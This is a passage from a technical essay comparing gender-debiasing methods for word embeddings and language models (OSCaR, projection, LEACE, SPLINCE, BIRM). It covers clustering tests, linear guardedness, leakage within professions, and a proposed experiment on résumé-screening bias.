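The clustering figures probably overstate how much of the remaining gender information is stereotype. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning ones included "rookie", "training_camp" and "teammates". Even an embedding free of stereotypes would put sports words near one another. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) similarly objects that one can often guess a word's stereotype from its legitimate meaning, so it is unclear how far apart stereotyped words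 should be. This is a good reason not to require a clustering accuracy of 50%. But a résumé-screening program can still use a word like "netball" as a clue to an applicant's gender, whatever the reason for the word's position in the embedding.

### What the same test would probably find for OSCaR

The OSCaR paper cites Gonen and Goldberg's result as a weakness of projection, but Dev and colleagues didn't run the clustering test on their own method, and nobody appears to have published one since. Later clustering experiments were mostly run to promote other methods. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports accuracies of 57% and 60% on stereotyped professions for its two methods, while most of the others it tested did no better than the original embedding. Passing the test doesn't prove that the gender information is gone, either. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) describes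 an embedding in which k-means accuracy fell to 53% but a nonlinear classifier could still separate the words.

We can predict much of OSCaR's result without running the test. In the rotated description, OSCaR changes two coordinates of each vector and leaves the other 298 alone, so a classifier that ignores those two makes the same predictions before and after OSCaR. OSCaR therefore can't push the best achievable accuracy below what the other 298 coordinates allow. In Gonen and Goldberg's experiment, a classifier without the gender direction still reached 88.9%. Removing the occupation direction as well would probably lower that accuracy only slightly, given how widely Kresin and colleagues found gender associations to be spread. I expect OSCaR to do no better than HD on this test, and perhaps worse, because it doesn't delete the gender direction.

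Because OSCaR's rotation is reversible, a flexible enough model could also in principle relearn the original link between gender and occupation.

In practice a model wouldn't need to undo anything. Suppose an applicant's vector has a gender coordinate g, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, and a coordinate j for how well the applicant fits an engineering job. OSCaR has made the two directions orthogonal. An employer now trains a linear score on past decisions in which men were favoured over equally qualified women, and the best fit turns out to be

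score = j + 0.5g

With j = 1, a man scores 1.5 and a woman 0.5. Orthogonality doesn't prevent this, because a linear model can give weight to both directions. OSCaR removes the link between gender and occupation from the embedding, but a model can still learn that link from its training data. If past decisions had been fair, the model would probably give g little weight, and OSCaR's approach would look much better.

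### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Erasure methods are designed to produce vectors that *linearly guard* gender, a property that OSCaR gives up. A set of vectors linearly guards gender if no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than a constant guess, such as always answering "60% likely to be female" when 60% of the group are women. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the average vector for men equals the average vector for women, which is easy to check.

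One half of the proof assumes that men and women have the same average vector. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average vector, so its average output is the same for both groups. For any convex measure of error (the usual kind in training), replacing each prediction with its group's average can't increase the expected error. This makes every prediction the same, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess.

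Subtracting the component along the difference between the two averages is enough to meet the condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets it while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. Write δ for the difference between the two group averages, μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For a concept with two values, and if Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula reduces to

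r(x) = x − [δ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / δ · Σ⁻¹δ] δ

Like projection, LEACE moves each vector along δ, but the distance also depends on the vector's other coordinates. For example, suppose vectors have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and men and women differ on average only in the first. Projection turns (a, b) into (0, b). LEACE turns it into (0.8b, b), replacing the first coordinate with the best linear prediction from the second. Neither result helps a linear classifier predict gender, but the average squared change is 1 for projection and 0.36 for LEACE.

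The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the method, and it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier would ruin the embedding, unless one knew in detail how the data arose.

Even within these limits, a downstream classifier can recover much of its bias. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and measured how well a linear classifier identified people's professions. The gap score is the same as in the RoBERTa biography test, and lower is better:

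| | Accuracy | Gap score |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Retraining the model undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from the vectors the model was trained on. The argument that a model can't use information it can't predict therefore needs to be qualified.

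### Equal averages can hide differences within a job

A likely explanation is that LEACE equalises men and women overall but not within each profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that these goals conflict whenever the task (here, profession) and the concept (here, gender) are associated. If the vectors guard the concept overall and still carry a linear signal for the task, they must leak the concept within at least one task group.

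Imagine equal numbers of nurses and engineers, where 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers are women. A score for "nurse" that depends only on the job, 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers, averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. If the score is to keep the same distance between nurses and engineers for both genders, women have to score 0.6 less than men in the same job:

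| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Engineers | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages now match, but anyone who knows a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the score. This is a serious problem for recruitment because an employer hiring a nurse compares nurses with one another, and here the men rank higher.

The experiments used images rather than text. After LEACE, information about the erased attribute persisted within task groups in all four image models tested on photographs of faces. The proposed alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the differences within each task group but keeps the overall difference. In the example, it would leave nurses at 1 and engineers at 0 regardless of gender. That seems a better definition of fairness for ranking applicants, although the vectors would still reveal as much about gender as the job itself does.

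### SPLINCE: erase the concept, keep the task

LEACE can also remove information the task needs. If most professors in the data are men, the direction that separates men from women overlaps with the one that separates professors from other people, so removing the first removes part of the second. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, NeurIPS, 2025) addresses this problem with SPLINCE. Of the erasure methods, SPLINCE is the closest in purpose to OSCaR, because both are meant to remove an unwanted association without losing useful information.

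SPLINCE looks for a matrix P to multiply every vector by. Let c(gender) be the list of covariances between each coordinate and gender, and c(task) the same for the task label. P has to satisfy two conditions:

P c(gender) = 0

P c(task) = c(task)

The first condition gives linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. Among all matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the vectors least on average.

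In two dimensions, only one map satisfies the conditions. Let c(gender) = (1, 0) and c(task) = (1, 1). An ordinary projection turns (a, b) into (0, b), so the task covariance shrinks from (1, 1) to (0, 1). SPLINCE turns (a, b) into (b, b), which sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. This projection is oblique because it moves points onto the line through the origin and (1, 1) parallel to the gender direction, not at right angles to the line. OSCaR would keep both directions and widen the angle between them from 45° to 90°.

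SPLINCE changes the embedding drastically when the two directions nearly coincide. If c(task) were (1, 0.1), it would turn (a, b) into (10b, b), magnifying small differences in b tenfold. If the directions coincided completely, no solution would exist. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that prioritizing the task can distort the embedding.

Researchers tested SPLINCE on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with gender and profession. In the first experiment, a BERT model classified people as professors or non-professors, and the researchers varied how strongly profession was tied to gender in the training data. In the most extreme version, 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. The test data had no such link. In that version, LEACE preserved only 7% of the squared length of the task covariance, while SPLINCE preserved all of it by design. As the link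 grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and ordinary projection, both on average accuracy and on accuracy for the combination of gender and profession with the worst results.

On the full collection, with 28 professions and their natural gender balance, the advantage disappeared. Here are the results, with the gap score in percentage points:

| | Accuracy, same classifier | Gap | Accuracy, retrained | Gap |
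|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

Holstege and colleagues prove that all methods that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is then retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLINCE can therefore help only when the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with regularisation.

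A language model's parameters usually stay fixed, and SPLINCE did better in that setting. The WinoBias test measures whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to. For example, a model might read that a mechanic gave a clerk a present because "he" had won the lottery, and then have to name the profession "he" refers to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of three Llama models, mainly on sentences that contradict a stereotype. It performed worse when the researchers applied it to more layers.

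The experiment closest to OSCaR's goal used prompts like "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" rise with one unit of each score, so 1 means no effect:

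| | Stereotype: unchanged | LEACE | SPLINCE | Factual: unchanged | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, leaving a slight effect in the opposite direction. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model, and in two models it made that effect stronger than before. This weakens Dev and colleagues' case against erasure, because an erasure method can apparently preserve definitional gender if someone specifies what to preserve.

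SPLINCE needs a lot of data, however. The professor experiment used 75,000 training biographies labelled with both gender and profession, and the pronoun experiment needed stereotype and factual scores for 219 training professions. The factual scores amount to a graded list of protected words, which is the kind of resource OSCaR was designed to avoid. OSCaR needs only two short seed lists. SPLINCE's requirement may not be an obstacle for an employer with thousands of labelled résumés, but it is a large one for someone publishing a general-purpose embedding, since there is no single task to label. Holstege and colleagues list OSCaR among the methods that sacrifice linear guardedness, but didn't include it in their experiments.

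### Traces of erasure and indirect stereotypes

Erasure can also make the removed labels recoverable. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, considers the case where someone fits a projection to a whole dataset and then publishes the result. Suppose that, after projection, three male items lie at 3, −1 and −2 along some axis. Their average is 0, and so is the average of the female items. If the label of the item at 3 is hidden, the other two male items average −1.5, so a classifier that picks the nearer average labels the hidden item female. The same happens with each of the other two male items. Because the classifier is wrong every time, reversing its answers gives the correct labels.

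Johansson proves this for projection along the difference between two group averages, and finds a similar pattern with INLP on product reviews labelled positive or negative. An algorithm given none of the labels could often reconstruct them perfectly by dividing the reviews into two groups so that the reviews within each group were as unlike one another as possible.

This is an argument against treating erasure as privacy protection, but not a strong one for OSCaR. The effect is strongest when vectors have many more dimensions than the dataset has items, but a word embedding usually has 300 dimensions and many thousands of words. Fitting the projection to separate data avoids the problem. Johansson also considers it harmless when the only goal is to train a model that doesn't rely on the concept.

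Indirect stereotypes are a bigger concern for every method discussed here. George and colleagues give the example of "handsome" and "engineer", which writers both use more often of men. The two words therefore occur together more than their meanings warrant, even in sentences that mention no gender. To measure such links, George and colleagues ran WEAT with stereotypically masculine and feminine adjectives in place of words like "he" and "she". They compared ordinary GloVe with CDS, which swaps gendered words in the training text, and with their own method, BIRM. The scores are medians over ten training runs:

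| | GloVe | CDS | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths–art, gendered words | 0.901 | −0.734 | 0.200 |
| Maths–art, stereotyped adjectives | 1.306 | 1.382 | 1.137 |
| Professions, stereotyped adjectives | 1.140 | 1.029 | 0.810 |

CDS reversed the direct association between gender and maths but left the indirect one as strong as before. BIRM corrects the word counts from which GloVe learns. If an engineer in the text is a man twice as often as a woman, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, BIRM estimates how often the two words would occur together if engineers were equally likely to be either:

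(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7

It therefore reduces the count by a seventh, but it only moderately lowered the indirect scores and requires retraining the embedding. George and colleagues tested neither projection nor OSCaR. OSCaR would probably preserve most of the link between "handsome" and "engineer", because most of the similarity between ordinary words comes from the 298 coordinates it doesn't change.

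### Do better embedding scores mean fairer applications?

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, gives evidence that a low bias score does not reliably mean a fair application, which makes all these findings more important. George and colleagues cite it and a 2022 paper by Orgad and Belinkov as reasons to be cautious about their own WEAT results.

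In the LEACE experiment, the vectors fully met the standard of linear guardedness, but the retrained classifier's gap score was still 0.158, down 20% from 0.198. In the SPLINCE experiments, LEACE reduced a retrained classifier's gap by only 8%. OSCaR, which guarantees nothing about what a classifier can recover, reduced it by 26% in Dev and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment. These studies used different models and changed different layers, so they don't show that OSCaR is better. But they give no sign that a stronger guarantee about the vectors produces a fairer classifier.

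High clustering accuracy after OSCaR would show that a résumé program had the opportunity to discriminate, but it wouldn't prove that the program did. A WEAT score near zero likewise doesn't prove that the program is fair.

### An experiment that could settle it for OSCaR

Testing whether a model takes that opportunity would require training it on biased decisions. Holstege and colleagues' professor experiment already provides most of the design:

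1. Represent each biography by GloVe vectors, in versions that are unchanged or treated with projection, LEACE, SPLINCE, OSCaR or ISR.
2. Train a new classifier on each version, with the link between gender and profession in the training data ranging from none to 90%.
3. Test every classifier on biographies without that link, and record its accuracy separately for men and women in each profession.
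4. Run SIRT on the versions that can be used for inference, to check whether definitional gender has survived.
5. Repeat everything with different random starting values, and with both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

If accuracy for the worst-served group falls as quickly with OSCaR as with the unchanged embedding when the training data become more biased, the gender information that OSCaR keeps is carrying bias, and the advocates of erasure are right that it should be removed for this use. If that accuracy holds up about as well with OSCaR as with SPLINCE, and OSCaR still does well on SIRT, there would be little reason to delete gender information or to collect the labels needed to delete it selectively.
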